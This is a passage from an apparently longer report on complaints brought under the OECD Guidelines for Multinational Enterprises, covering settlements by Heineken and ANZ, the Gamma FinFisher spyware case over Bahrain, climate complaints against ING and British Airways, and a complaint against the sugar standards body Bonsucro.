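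Heineken also promised a policy on operating in volatile and conflict-affected countries, and a review of its existing policies against the OECD Guidelines. The contact point had recommended checking progress in the summer of 2018. It followed up in April 2021 and concluded that the parties had fully carried out the agreement, according to the OECD's *Former employees of Bralima & Heineken and Bralima*.

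The contact point regretted that others could not learn from the secret terms, but argued that confidentiality might encourage more companies to talk openly. Kwant objects that the contact point never explained why this settlement needed to be secret, even though the OECD's rules make transparency the default. The objection is fair, but Heineken would probably have offered less, or nothing, if former employees of all its subsidiaries could have read the terms.

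### ANZ and the Cambodian sugar plantation

In 2011 ANZ lent $40 million, through a joint venture in Cambodia, to Phnom Penh Sugar, a company owned by the senator and tycoon Ly Yong Phat. Inclusive Development International's *Cambodia* reports that the company had used police and soldiers to take farmland from more than 1,100 families for a plantation and refinery. Inclusive Development International learned of the loan in January 2014 from two leaked assessments. ANZ pressed Phnom Penh Sugar to make amends, without success, and their business relationship ended that year. In October 2014 Inclusive Development International and a local group, Equitable Cambodia, complained to the Australian contact point on behalf of 681 families. They wanted ANZ to hand over its profit from the loan.

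Mediation began in September 2015 and had failed by January 2016. The contact point did not issue its final statement until June 2018, and published it that October. It found the loan "difficult to reconcile" with the bank's own policies, because the risks "would likely have been readily apparent". It recommended better due diligence and a channel for complaints, but said nothing about paying the families. OECD Watch reports that the contact point did not see guidance on redress as part of its role.

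ANZ's chief executive, Shayne Elliott, told a parliamentary committee in October 2018 that the bank would consider compensation. He said the profit would have been small, but "that doesn't mean we shouldn't do the right thing" (quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ANZ mulling payout to sugar project victims*). Two months later the bank refused to pay. According to Equitable Cambodia and Inclusive Development International's *ANZ Declines to ‘Do the Right Thing’ for Displaced Cambodian Farmers* (2018), Elliott argued that the loan had not funded the land purchases and that the sugar company was not yet a customer when it acquired the land. The two organisations replied that the plantation and refinery were one project and that evictions had continued after the loan.

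They kept up pressure on the bank through the press, members of parliament and its annual meeting. Accountability Console also credits the timing, because a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers, was then examining misconduct by Australian banks. Both sides eventually asked the contact point to help again, and on 7 February 2020 its independent examiner brought the bank, the two organisations and the families together.

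The parties reached an agreement, the exact terms of which are confidential. In a joint statement attached to the Australian National Contact Point's *Follow Up Statement* (2020), ANZ acknowledged that its due diligence had been inadequate and promised to contribute its gross profit from the loan, while noting that it was not legally liable. The bank also agreed to strengthen its human rights policies and complaint channel, and it launched a new channel in November 2021. The payments were complete that month, according to Inclusive Development International and Equitable Cambodia's *ANZ payment to displaced Cambodian families brings landmark human rights case* (2021).

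| | Heineken and Bralima | ANZ and Phnom Penh Sugar |
|---|---|---|
| From complaint to agreement | 20 months | 5 years and 4 months |
| Money | €1.1 million to about $2 million, depending on the source | Gross profit on a $40 million loan; amount undisclosed |
| People reached | 168 former workers | 1,096 families |
| Published criticism of the company before it agreed to pay | None | Final statement of June 2018 |

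ANZ's payment reached far more people than Heineken's but probably gave each of them less. Every $1 million of profit would come to about $900 per family, and part of the money went to local projects. One recipient, Pin Sokhim, said it was "not a lot" but would help. The families did not get their land back, and the dispute with the sugar company was still going on when the payments ended.

### What made payment possible

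The Heineken settlement suggests four conditions for a payment: victims the parties can name, a loss they can measure, a parent company willing to negotiate, and an active contact point. The ANZ case met some of these only in part.

Naming the victims helped in both complaints, but the list did not have to be complete at the start. The Bukavu workers were a fixed group with a signed mandate. The Cambodian complaint began with 681 families, and the two organisations certified the final 1,096 after ANZ had agreed to pay. ANZ needed someone it could trust to draw up the list and distribute the money.

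The parties needed a figure they could both defend, but it did not have to measure the harm. In Bukavu, an expert could compare what Bralima had paid with what Congolese law required. Nobody did the equivalent for the Cambodian families' land, homes and lost harvests. ANZ instead paid out its own gain, which was easy to calculate from its books but had no necessary relation to what the families had lost. The contact point endorsed this approach in 2020, saying that handing over revenue may be one way for a company to meet the OECD Guidelines.

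The company's willingness seems necessary, since no contact point can order a payment. But Heineken was willing partly because refusing might have harmed it, and ANZ agreed after first refusing. ANZ had lent money to the sugar company but did not own it, so the company that pays does not have to be a parent company. It may be enough for a business to have money, a reputation to protect and some responsibility for the harm.

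The two cases differed most in what the contact point contributed. The Dutch one sent a mediator to Bukavu, helped with travel and monitored the talks for months. The Australian one admitted that it had taken an "unacceptably long time", and a 2017 review ranked it among the worst performers, according to Inclusive Development International's *ANZ bank issued rare rebuke by Australian oversight body* (2018). Campaigners were mostly responsible for changing ANZ's position, but the contact point gave them an official criticism to use and was willing to return to a complaint it had closed.

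Two successes cannot show which of the four conditions are necessary, but later complaints about Bralima show that the four are not sufficient. In October 2018 another former employee, Maurice Kajangu, complained about his dismissal to the same contact point. According to the OECD's *Maurice Kajangu & Bralima, Heineken N.V*, the contact point rejected the complaint for lack of substantiation, but he and the company reached an agreement during a follow-up in 2021. Four more former workers complained in 2019 about their dismissals and compensation. The OECD reports that the contact point turned them away because it saw only individual labour disputes with no wider implications. The 168 former workers had raised a bigger issue, alleging mass dismissals with a rebel movement's approval. They also had two organisations advising them, as the Cambodian families did, and such support may be another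 condition.

Heineken sold the Bukavu brewery to a Mauritian company for one euro in November 2025. OECD Watch reports that 22 former Bralima workers filed a new complaint with the Dutch contact point on 14 April 2026, alleging illegal dismissals and human rights violations, many of them connected to the current conflict in Congo, as well as corruption in the brewery's sale. The case is ongoing, and the workers have asked for public anonymity because they fear for their safety.

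## Gamma International: surveillance software and secret customers

In the Heineken mediation, an expert could check the workers' claims against surviving records, but Gamma International UK (Gamma), which sold spyware to police and security forces, would not say who its customers were. The UK contact point still found in December 2014 that Gamma had not met its human rights responsibilities. It could not establish whether Gamma had supplied Bahrain, the country the complaint was about, although documents leaked a few months earlier suggest that it had.

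### FinFisher and the activists in Bahrain

Gamma's product FinFisher was a trojan, a program that gets onto a person's computer in disguise. It let the customer listen to and record private conversations, and copy messages and address books. Gamma marketed it for criminal investigations.

On 1 February 2013 Privacy International, which campaigns against intrusive surveillance, complained to the UK contact point with four other groups: the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), Reporters Without Borders, the Bahrain Center for Human Rights and Bahrain Watch. They alleged that Gamma had supplied FinFisher to the Bahraini authorities, who used it against pro-democracy activists. Security forces then detained some of these activists, who had committed no crime, and tortured some of them. The complainants said that Gamma knew or should have known that this was likely. They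 also argued that Gamma could still act, because FinFisher would stop working without regular updates to get past new security software.

The technical evidence came from malware that activists received in April and May 2012. One recipient belonged to a complainant organisation, and a colleague there helped analyse the software. According to the summary in the UK National Contact Point's initial assessment (2013), the malware had features like those Gamma advertised and contained links to trade names and websites registered to Gamma. It also seemed to still be in use, with a server receiving regular updates that the analysts thought probably came from the company.

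This was good evidence that the software was FinFisher, but weaker evidence that Gamma had sold it to Bahrain. The managing director of Gamma's German sister company had told the press that Gamma had made no such sale, and that the activists might have received a stolen demonstration copy. The analysis could not rule that out, though it is hard to see why Gamma would have kept updating a stolen copy. In Reporters Without Borders' *Summary of OECD Complaints*, the complainants themselves presented their evidence as grounds for an investigation.

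### A company that would neither confirm nor deny

Gamma replied through its lawyers in March 2013 that it sold FinFisher only to the police and security forces of sovereign states. It said its contracts required it to keep customers' identities secret, so it would neither confirm nor deny that any country was a customer. This position was hard to reconcile with the denial its sister company had already given to the press.

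The company said it would not supply FinFisher where it believed the customer would use it to repress civil rights. But it thought a ban on sales to every country criticised for its human rights record would be impractical, and pointed out that the British government itself cooperated with such countries on crime and security. It also rejected a remote off switch, arguing that nobody would buy a surveillance system that the seller could shut down. In May it added that it had stopped exporting the product in April 2012.

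Neither of Gamma's arguments showed how the company checked a particular buyer, though it had a point about the off switch, and a blanket ban is not the only way to screen customers. Gamma had been considering a civil rights policy and sent the contact point a draft written for the whole Gamma Group, but said it was not yet convinced the policy could work. The contact point took this as support for the allegation that Gamma had no policy commitment to human rights.

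The contact point accepted the complaint in June 2013. It acknowledged that neither side had provided direct evidence of a sale to Bahrain, but concluded that the product "may have been used against Bahraini activists". It considered this enough to examine whether Gamma had carried out due diligence and dealt with any harm. Because the company had not explained its connection to events in Bahrain, the contact point left open whether Gamma had caused the harm, contributed to it or was only linked to it through a customer.

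The mediation that followed achieved little. OECD Watch reports that the contact point appointed an outside mediator, but that the two sides met only once, without an agreed agenda. Gamma sent an external lawyer who could not make decisions and did not know the technology. The complainants wanted to discuss their allegations, but the lawyer wanted only to set more dates. The parties then exchanged written statements without reaching agreement, and the contact point went on to judge the complaint.

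### What the contact point found

The final statement is dated December 2014, and Privacy International (2015) announced the result on 26 February 2015. Privacy International's *OECD Complaint v. Gamma (Surveillance Technology Exports from UK to Bahrain)* lists seven paragraphs of the OECD Guidelines that the contact point found Gamma had not observed. The list does not include the four paragraphs on causing, contributing to or being linked to harm, which the complaint had also cited.

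| What the OECD Guidelines ask of a company | Conclusion about Gamma |
|---|---|
| Respect human rights | Not observed |
| Carry out due diligence | Not observed |
| Have a policy commitment to human rights | Not observed |
| Encourage business partners to behave responsibly | Not observed |
| Provide or cooperate in remedy | Not observed |
| Avoid causing or contributing to harm | No breach found |
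| Try to prevent or reduce harm linked to its products by a business relationship | No breach found |

The contact point could not verify that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, so it had no firm basis for the last two. The finding on remedy is harder to explain, since that paragraph concerns companies that have identified harm they caused or contributed to. With that finding, the contact point recommended that if Gamma identified misuse of its products, it should cooperate with official processes that victims used to seek remedy.

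The British contact point also recommended that Gamma look beyond formal sanctions when vetting customers and take account of international evidence and British government advice. It advised Gamma to join industry schemes on good practice and to be as open as its sector allowed. It held that a company should press its business partners to respect human rights even when those partners are state agencies, as Krajewski, Bozorgzad and Heß (2016) point out in their study of the German contact point.

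According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Spyware Biz Gamma Slammed for Human Rights Failings*, the contact point also called Gamma's engagement with the procedure "unsatisfactory" and said that the company's legal team had "raised obstacles" to progress. ECCHR's *Die OECD-Verfahren zu Überwachungstechnologie gegen Gamma und Trovicor* (2015), an assessment by one of the complainants, notes that the contact point missed its own deadlines for both the initial assessment and the final statement without offering a new timetable.

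### Trovicor and the German contact point

Within days, the same five groups complained to the German contact point about Trovicor, a Munich company that had once been part of Siemens. Trovicor worked on systems that let security agencies intercept, record and analyse phone and internet traffic in bulk. The groups alleged that it had maintained such a system for the Bahraini government.

Privacy International's *German OECD NCP unwilling to investigate role of German company* describes the case of Abdul Ghani Al Khanjar, a school administrator and human rights activist. In 2010 interrogators in Bahrain read out his text messages and phone conversations while torturing him. Siemens had originally sold the surveillance technology, according to a Bloomberg report that Privacy International cites. A spokesperson for Nokia Siemens Networks, Trovicor's predecessor, had confirmed that Trovicor maintained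 surveillance technology for Bahraini agencies.

Trovicor refused to discuss its customers, citing business secrets. In November 2013 the German contact point decided that the complainants had not substantiated a business relationship with Bahrain, so it would not examine the company's part in any abuses. It offered mediation only on whether Trovicor had a system for assessing human rights risks in general. The complainants asked unsuccessfully for the decision to be reconsidered. They refused the mediation on 30 January 2014, and the contact point closed the complaint that May without finding a breach or making any recommendation.

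The evidence partly explains the difference. The complainants had traces of Gamma's product on activists' devices from 2012, but their evidence about Trovicor concerned maintenance a few years earlier. The German contact point did not think this showed that the company was present in Bahrain in 2011, when the protests began. Still, the evidence against Trovicor was stronger in one respect, because it included an admission by the company's predecessor. The German contact point's own guide required only credible allegations and expressly ruled out a burden of proof like a court's. ECCHR seems right that the complaint met that test.

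The British and German contact points also saw their job differently. The British one was willing to make a determination if mediation failed, while the German one declined to make recommendations because it saw the procedure as voluntary and aimed only at mediation. ECCHR attributes some of the British contact point's impartiality to its steering board, on which business, trade unions and civil society sat alongside officials. But in July 2014 the British contact point rejected a complaint about six telecommunications companies and the mass interception of private communications (UK National Contact Point, 2014).

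The complainants' decision to walk out is debatable. They argued that mediation was pointless if the company would not discuss the central allegation, and that the procedure exists to deal with actual wrongs, not to talk about policy in the abstract. Yet most of the British contact point's findings against Gamma concerned its policy and checks, which was roughly the subject the German contact point had offered to discuss with Trovicor. Unlike in Britain, however, the complainants in Germany had little prospect of a finding if the talks failed.

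### What came to light later

In August 2014, when the UK contact point had drafted but not yet issued its final statement, Bahrain Watch reported on data leaked from Gamma that appeared to show communications with a Bahraini customer between 2010 and 2012. The Intercept (2014) reports that FinFisher was a Gamma subsidiary at the time of the surveillance in the leaked documents. Bahrain denied involvement, and its media attaché in Washington said people were wrongly associating malware with the government.

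If the documents are genuine, the theory that a demonstration copy was stolen looks very weak, and the determination was too cautious. Privacy International told the contact point about the leak in December 2015. The UK National Contact Point's *Follow up statement after recommendations in complaint from Privacy International* (2016) recorded the new information without assessing it, and noted only that the contact point had previously been unable to verify a sale. As in the Vedanta complaint, the follow-up was less thorough than the original examination.

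FinFisher had become an independent business in Germany in 2013, and Gamma International UK had stopped trading the same year, though it still existed legally. The contact point had invited the wider Gamma Group to note its recommendations, but the group refused to show its human rights policy to either Privacy International or the BBC. Gamma International UK did not respond to the request for an update. In February 2016 the contact point concluded that the company had made "no progress (or effort)" towards meeting the recommendations and had chosen not to engage. Security companies had attended a workshop held by the contact point in July 2015, and nobody there had suggested that good practice was impossible in their field.

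The separate FinFisher business became insolvent in 2022. In May 2023 prosecutors in Munich charged four of its former managers over sales of spyware to Turkey without an export licence. The charges do not concern Bahrain, but they suggest that weak controls on customers remained a problem after FinFisher left Gamma.

### Evidence that only the company holds

Neither contact point could order a company to produce a contract or a customer list. This mattered less in the Vedanta complaint, because attendance sheets, census figures and court orders were available from other sources. The best evidence of a secret spyware sale is in the buyer's and seller's files, so without a leak, an outsider can show that the software reached a victim but may never be able to show how.

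Withholding information protects a company better on some questions than on others. Gamma could have shown the contact point a working policy and a procedure for vetting buyers without naming any of them, but it produced a draft that it doubted it could use. The contact point could therefore reach a conclusion about Gamma's due diligence, but not about its responsibility for what happened to particular people in Bahrain. Krajewski and his co-authors add that companies have more reason to withhold information as the complaint procedure becomes more influential.

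The Carnegie Endowment (2013) reported that activists thought the OECD Guidelines toothless, and that they and some lawmakers wanted tighter export rules for sensitive equipment instead. Public authorities with legal powers also made little visible progress with Gamma. British officials had told the company in August 2012 that some of its products needed an export licence. Privacy International sent a 186-page dossier to the tax and customs authority, which enforces licensing, but the authority refused to say whether it was investigating. In May 2014 a court ruled this blanket refusal unlawful. Privacy International also made two criminal complaints that year, one of them on behalf of three Bahraini activists with asylum in Britain, according to its *NCA Bahrain Hacking*. The National Crime Agency was still investigating both in February 2016, a year after the contact point had published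 its finding.

There is a good case for findings about process. ECCHR argues that the Gamma complaint showed the procedure can work even when a company denies or will not confirm the business. If contact points required proof of the sale first, a confidentiality clause would be a complete defence. Due diligence is also meant to prevent harm, so a company that sells spyware without it is at fault whether or not Bahrain was a customer, and a finding to that effect covers every customer, including those nobody has discovered. Krajewski and colleagues see support for this approach even in the German decision. In their reading, the contact point's offer to discuss Trovicor's risk management implied that such a company needs a system for assessing human rights risks wherever it operates.

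However, it brought the activists neither compensation nor an official answer about who had spied on them. Without seeing a company's customer list, a contact point cannot easily check whether the company follows its own policy. Gamma might have avoided the finding that it had no policy by adopting its draft, even if it turned away no buyers.

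## ING and British Airways: complaints about climate targets and claims

Environmental organisations brought complaints against the Dutch bank ING and British Airways over what the companies had promised or said about greenhouse gas emissions. Nobody claimed to be a victim, and much of the harm at issue lay in the future. The OECD Guidelines allow such complaints, which may allege a potential breach as well as an actual one. ING eventually published climate targets, though it had begun looking for a way to set them two years before the complaint. The complaint against British Airways took almost 28 months to reach an offer of mediation.

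### A bank without targets for its loans

On 8 May 2017 Oxfam Novib, Greenpeace Netherlands, Friends of the Earth Netherlands (Milieudefensie) and BankTrack, which campaigns on bank lending, complained about ING to the Dutch contact point. ING reported its direct emissions, but it had not reported its "financed emissions", meaning those of the companies and projects it lent to, or set targets for reducing them. According to OECD Watch, the organisations alleged breaches of the disclosure, environment and consumer chapters. They wanted ING to publish its financed emissions and bring them into line with limiting global warming to 1.5°C, the more ambitious goal of the 2015 Paris Agreement.

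Contact points had rejected three earlier climate complaints, against Volkswagen, Vattenfall and Statoil, as outside the scope of the Guidelines, according to *Corporate Climate Change Responsibilities Under the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises* (Aristova, Higham and colleagues, 2024). The Dutch contact point accepted the ING complaint on 14 November 2017. It was the first climate complaint that any contact point had accepted, according to BankTrack's *Dutch NCP on OECD Guidelines* (2019).

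ING (2017) called the complaint "impractical", "unnecessary" and "groundless". It said that no international standard existed for calculating financed emissions, and that many of its clients were unlisted companies that published no emissions data. It added that a UN scientific report on whether the 1.5°C goal was feasible was not due until the end of 2018. The bank also said that it was already talking to the complainants, and that BankTrack itself had singled it out as the only bank to report in detail on its loans for coal mining.

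The objection about data was fair, but it concerned only how soon ING could report, and ING said it wanted to publish the figures. The bank accepted the contact point's offer of a confidential dialogue, so what is known about the talks comes mainly from the participants. In Alfsen's *Groundbreaking climate change complaint*, an article for the Norwegian contact point's annual report, ING's staff said they had at first thought the complaint unfair. They said the talks soon became less adversarial, with help from outside experts the bank was allowed to bring.

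The contact point published its final statement on 19 April 2019. The Netherlands National Contact Point's *Evaluation of the NCP Final Statement dated 19 April 2019* (2020) quotes it as holding that ING and other commercial banks should "put effort into defining, where appropriate, concrete targets". Those targets should bring a bank's impact towards alignment with national policy and international commitments, most relevantly the Paris Agreement. BankTrack described the result in stronger terms, as a ruling that banks "must" publish climate targets in line with the Paris Agreement. The contact point also encouraged ING to set intermediate targets, but acknowledged that measuring financed emissions was a new field. It made no finding on whether ING had breached the Guidelines in 2017.

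The difference in wording matters because a bank could make considerable effort without defining a target. The Australian contact point read the same 2011 version of the Guidelines even more narrowly. Bushfire victims and Friends of the Earth Australia had complained about ANZ, the bank in the Cambodian sugar case. According to Aristova and colleagues, the contact point decided that the Guidelines set no clear expectations on climate and that ANZ had engaged with climate issues enough to meet them.

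The 2023 revision largely settled the question in favour of the Dutch reading. Companies should now set measurable, science-based targets consistent with international commitments. Macchi treats the ING complaint as a forerunner of the new text and says the official commentary calls for short-, medium- and long-term targets. These should cover indirect emissions "to the extent possible", which still leaves a bank some discretion.

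### What ING agreed to and what it did

ING had announced most of its concessions before the final statement. In December 2017, a month after the contact point accepted the complaint, ING promised to reduce its exposure to thermal coal to nearly zero by 2025 and to finance no new coal-fired power stations. In September 2018 it said it would steer its lending towards the Paris goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. Its Terra method compares the bank's loans in carbon-intensive sectors, such as power, steel and cement, with a climate scenario. For mortgages, it uses the homes' energy labels to estimate emissions.

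In the final statement, the complainants welcomed Terra, and ING said that it fully intended to set intermediate targets. The two sides also agreed to jointly ask the Dutch government to request new scenarios from the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose projections banks use to judge their lending. The scenarios were to show how the world could have a 66% chance of limiting warming to below 1.5°C.

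Oil and gas remained the main dispute. The complainants doubted that Terra worked for this sector, because hardly any oil company had adequate plans to meet the Paris goals and because ING left oil traders out of its calculations. ING replied that emissions depend on how much fuel companies produce, not on who trades it. The complainants also pointed out that most of ING's energy loans still went to fossil fuel companies, while its Dutch rival Rabobank had split its energy loans evenly between fossil fuels and sustainable energy. They also objected that ING's targets ignored the investments on its own balance sheet and those it managed for clients. ING said it had started with lending because its impact was greatest there.

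ING published its first Terra report in September 2019, seven months earlier than promised. Most of its targets were for 2040 or 2050, and only commercial property had interim targets. The contact point met both sides in June 2020 and ended the procedure that November. By then ING had published a second report, with a target of cutting its finance for oil and gas extraction by 19% between 2019 and 2040. That is less than one percentage point a year, which helps to explain why the campaigners were not satisfied.

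ING joined the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a group of banks with climate commitments, in August 2021, according to its *How we engage*. In December 2023, when it announced further changes to its energy lending, ING (2023) acknowledged that it still financed more unsustainable than sustainable activity. It described this as a reflection of the global economy.

### How much of this came from the complaint

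The complaint did not produce the method. In May 2015, ING had committed to a method that the Science Based Targets initiative, a project of environmental organisations and consultants, was going to develop. It had also stopped taking on new coal ventures that year, and by 2017 it was running pilots to measure its financed emissions. ING's staff told Alfsen that their search for a method ran parallel to the complaint. They had an interest in saying so, but the bank had already mentioned the 2015 commitment and the pilots in its reply of November 2017, before the dialogue began.

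The complaint's effect on the coal decision is harder to judge. The timing suggests that it may have sped up the decision, but ING's coal-mining finance had already fallen by 26% in 2016, and no public evidence shows what the bank would have done without the complaint.

The intermediate targets are a more likely effect of the complaint. The complainants asked for them, the contact point encouraged them, and ING published a few of them before the parties met again. ING might have published the same reports without the complaint, but the complaint also set a date on which ING had to account for its progress to its critics in front of a government office.

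The joint request to the government clearly came out of the dialogue, but its influence on the IEA is doubtful. The agency published its first 1.5°C scenario in October 2020. The Dutch economics ministry said the IEA was already working on the question, and ING's head of business ethics described the request as one of many such calls.

### British Airways and its "long history" of reducing emissions

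The charity Possible, which campaigns for a zero-carbon Britain, complained to the UK contact point on 23 November 2023. It challenged more than 20 statements by British Airways about emissions, fuel efficiency, carbon credits and alternative fuels. It wanted the airline to withdraw the statements, publish corrections and make no similar claims in future. British Airways replied that its statements were accurate and complied with British law, and that Possible's complaint was really about the whole industry and government policy.

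The UK National Contact Point's *Initial assessment* (2026), published on 16 March, accepted parts of the complaint about emissions and efficiency and rejected the rest:

| What Possible challenged | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| "A long history of managing and reducing our carbon emissions" | Accepted | Information on the airline's total emissions made the challenge credible |
| New aircraft "up to 40% more fuel-efficient" than old ones | Accepted in part | The airline's performance compared with other airlines merits examination |
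| Fuel savings described without total emissions | Rejected | The document gave enough context |
| Carbon credits, including "fly carbon neutral" | Rejected | The website contained caveats, and the airline said it had removed this phrase before the complaint |
| The term "sustainable aviation fuel" and claims about its benefits | Rejected | Not substantiated |
| Lobbying against a duty to tell customers about a flight's emissions | Rejected | Outside the Guidelines, and the parent company had done it |

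Possible used the airline's reports to show that its emissions had generally risen, apart from falls around the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic. British Airways defended the first statement by saying that it was the first airline to report its emissions, more than 20 years ago, and had joined a British emissions trading scheme in 2003. This supports the word "managing" but is little evidence of "reducing". The contact point accepted the challenge under the consumer chapter, which asks companies not to mislead by what they say or leave out. The sentence was still on the airline's website when Possible complained, so both the 2011 and the 2023 Guidelines apply to it.

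The contact point will assess the efficiency claim under the 2011 version of the same rule and three other 2011 provisions. Under the environment chapter, companies should give the public adequate and verifiable information on environmental impacts, and give customers accurate information about products. Under the consumer chapter, the information should be clear and complete enough for an informed choice. Unlike the ING complainants, Possible did not cite the disclosure chapter, so any duty to publish information has to come from these provisions.

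Leigh Day's *British Airways' misleading climate claims need investigating, rules complaints body* (2026), an account by Possible's lawyers, presents the decision as covering the airline's path to net zero emissions. But the contact point accepted only parts of the complaint that concern the airline's past record and its efficiency relative to competitors, not whether it will reach net zero by 2050 as promised. Leigh Day also criticises the rejection of the fuel claims, because Britain's advertising regulator has found that such claims can mislead.

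Possible welcomed the offer of mediation. If either side declines, the contact point will decide on the accepted parts of the complaint and report any breach it finds to the government's export finance department. In April 2026 the Climate Litigation Database's *Complaint against Virgin Atlantic and British Airways under the OECD Guidelines* still listed the case as pending.

An earlier complaint gives some reason to doubt how well the British contact point handles such questions. In 2021 a group of organisations complained about the energy company Drax's statements on the climate effects of burning wood for electricity. In March 2026 a review committee found that the contact point had judged Drax by British government policy instead of the OECD Guidelines, and recommended that it reconsider the complaint. The committee also found that the contact point's failings, including undisclosed meetings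 with government departments, had created an appearance of bias, according to Mishcon de Reya (2026), the complainants' lawyers. In its British Airways assessment, published 12 days after the committee's report, the contact point avoided the mistake of substituting government policy for the Guidelines, writing that obeying domestic law does not necessarily mean observing them.

### When a company changes or drops a promise

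The ING complaint relied mainly on a duty to set and report goals, so it could challenge a company for having said nothing. The complainants did not need to find a false statement or a person harmed by ING's loans. This approach suits climate change, because so many companies and governments contribute to it that tracing a particular flood or fire to one bank is nearly impossible. But without identifiable victims there is nobody to compensate, and the most a complaint can achieve is better reporting and stronger targets. In April 2019, for example, the Polish insurer PZU agreed to include in its reports most of the climate and environmental information a complainant had asked for, according to FIDH's *Examples of specific instances cases examined by the various NCPs*.

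If ING quietly replaced its 2040 oil and gas target with a weaker one, the change would not in itself breach the Guidelines, because companies should review their targets from time to time. But under the 2023 text they should also report publicly on their progress, so a complainant could object that ING had stopped reporting on the old target. Whether the new target was strong enough would depend on climate science and the Paris Agreement. A contact point could therefore ask for an explanation, but would probably not hold the bank to its original number. The same would apply to AI developers' safety promises, though there may be no agreed outside standard to compare them with.

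A company that drops a target still has a duty to have one. If ING dropped its targets altogether, it would be in the same position as in 2017, and the complaint would be easier to win under the 2023 text than it was then.

The duty not to mislead is more precise, because a contact point can compare a claim with the company's own figures. Its weakness is that the company can withdraw the claim. In 2019 the environmental law group ClientEarth complained to the UK contact point about BP advertisements that promoted renewable energy, although more than 96% of the company's annual spending went to fossil fuels. BP withdrew the advertisements in February 2020 and promised not to replace them, so the contact point dropped the complaint. People who had already seen the advertisements got no official correction.

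Slow procedures make it easier for companies to delete disputed claims. Possible also complained about Virgin Atlantic in November 2023, but the UK National Contact Point did not publish its *Initial assessment* (2026) until 1 May 2026. By then the airline had updated its website, and the contact point had trouble establishing when some of the statements had been online. Dated copies of the claims would help anyone planning such a complaint.

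The Virgin complaint also shows how failing to mention an old target can mislead. The airline had published emissions targets for 2026, 2030 and 2040 without mentioning, according to Possible, that it had missed its 2020 target. Virgin answered that its website and annual report gave a "snapshot" of its plans, and that the annual report was for shareholders and finance professionals, not consumers. The contact point nevertheless decided that the omission merited examination under both the environment and consumer chapters. This is not yet a finding against Virgin, but if the contact point upholds the allegation, companies will find it harder to announce new targets without disclosing what happened to their previous ones.

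This argument would be weaker against a company that stopped talking about targets entirely, because the omission would not distort any new promise. A complainant would then have to rely on the duty to set and report goals, which is a good reason to cite both duties from the start. Neither duty helps much against a company that openly abandons a promise, unless an outside standard required that promise.

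Even a successful dialogue offers limited protection against a company later retreating from its policy. The Dutch contact point asked to be kept informed about ING's climate policy after 2020, but it had closed the procedure, so examining any later retreat would have required a new complaint. Instead, Milieudefensie, one of the four original complainants, sued the bank over its climate policy in March 2025. ING (2025) called Milieudefensie's demands unrealistic and said it would have preferred to continue the dialogue.

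## Bonsucro: a complaint against a voluntary standards body

Bonsucro sets a standard for sugar cane, and companies join it to show that they behave responsibly. In March 2019 three human rights organisations complained to the UK contact point that Bonsucro had readmitted the Thai sugar company Mitr Phol, although the company had never compensated Cambodian villagers who lost their land to its plantations. The contact point found against Bonsucro on the main issues in January 2022. Mitr Phol paid the villagers in 2025, probably more because of a lawsuit in Thailand than because of the complaint.

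### Bonsucro and the evictions

Bonsucro is a non-profit company in London. In 2019 it had more than 500 members in over 40 countries, including farmers, mills, traders and large buyers such as Coca-Cola. Every member signs a code of conduct. Members that want certification must also pass an outside firm's audit against Bonsucro's Production Standard, which covers matters such as labour conditions and legal title to land. For example, FoodChain ID's *Notice of Consultation to Interested Parties* (2026) announced that the firm would audit a Mitr Phol mill in Thailand that September and invited comments from anyone affected.

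The members pay for all this. Bonsucro earned £727,875 from membership fees and £293,683 from certification commissions in the 2015–16 financial year, according to Inclusive Development International's complaint, *Specific instance under the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises* (2019). In return, members can show buyers and investors that a recognised body has accepted them.

In January 2008 the Cambodian government granted 70-year land concessions in Oddar Meanchey province to three companies connected to Mitr Phol. The complainants say at least 711 families in five villages lost land over the next two years. In the village of O'Bat Moan, security forces and company workers demolished 154 homes in April 2008, and police and hired workers burned down about 100 more in October 2009. One community leader, Hoy Mai, travelled to the capital while pregnant to petition the prime minister.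 The authorities jailed her, and she gave birth in prison.

Mitr Phol denied involvement in human rights violations. It left Cambodia in 2015, when its concessions ended, and asked the government to return the land to the villagers, but the government did not return it.

### Eight years in Bonsucro's own complaint process

The villagers' representatives first complained to Bonsucro in January 2011, seven months after Mitr Phol had joined. The company left that July without addressing the complaint. In March 2012 the chair of Bonsucro's complaints committee assured the representatives in writing that Mitr Phol would have to take up the complaint again if it wanted to return. But in mid-2015 Bonsucro readmitted the company without that condition. Bonsucro's chief executive later explained that nobody had objected during a 30-day consultation. Bonsucro had not told the representatives about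 the application, and they learned of the readmission by accident.

That October the National Human Rights Commission of Thailand, after a two-year investigation, found that Mitr Phol had breached its human rights responsibilities and should compensate the families. Two weeks later Bonsucro gave Mitr Phol its annual sustainability award.

The organisations complained to Bonsucro again in February 2016. Its board dismissed the complaint at the end of 2018, saying that it could consider only what Mitr Phol had done as a member. The last evictions had taken place eight months before the company joined. Bonsucro's published rules, however, excluded earlier conduct only if it had no relevance to the member's current activities. By 2018 Mitr Phol no longer operated in Cambodia, but it was still refusing to compensate the families.

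Inclusive Development International also objected that the board, which included some of Mitr Phol's biggest customers, decided complaints itself, and that nobody assessing this complaint had spoken to the villagers. Bonsucro did visit Cambodia in November 2015 to look into land disputes, and the UK contact point later found evidence that it had tried to put the organisations in touch with Mitr Phol. But Bonsucro knew in 2011 when the evictions had happened, so it is hard to see why it took almost eight years to decide that those dates ruled the complaint out.

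### Can a non-profit be a multinational enterprise?

Inclusive Development International, Equitable Cambodia and LICADHO, a Cambodian human rights group, complained to the UK contact point about Bonsucro on 11 March 2019. The first two had also brought the complaint about ANZ. Neither Thailand nor Cambodia adhered to the OECD Guidelines, so the villagers had no obvious contact point for a complaint about Mitr Phol itself. Bonsucro argued that the complainants were using it to complain about Mitr Phol, its member, and that the contact point was the wrong place to do so.

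The complainants relied on a Swiss decision of May 2018 about the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), which certifies palm oil much as Bonsucro certifies sugar. The Swiss contact point had held that the key question was whether an organisation engages in commercial activities, regardless of its legal form or whether it seeks a profit. The RSPO did, because much of its income came from the palm oil trade and its label made members' products more valuable. The contact point had also accepted a complaint about the conservation charity WWF, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss investigate responsible business conduct for charities*. Bonsucro replied that its activities were not comparable to the RSPO's.

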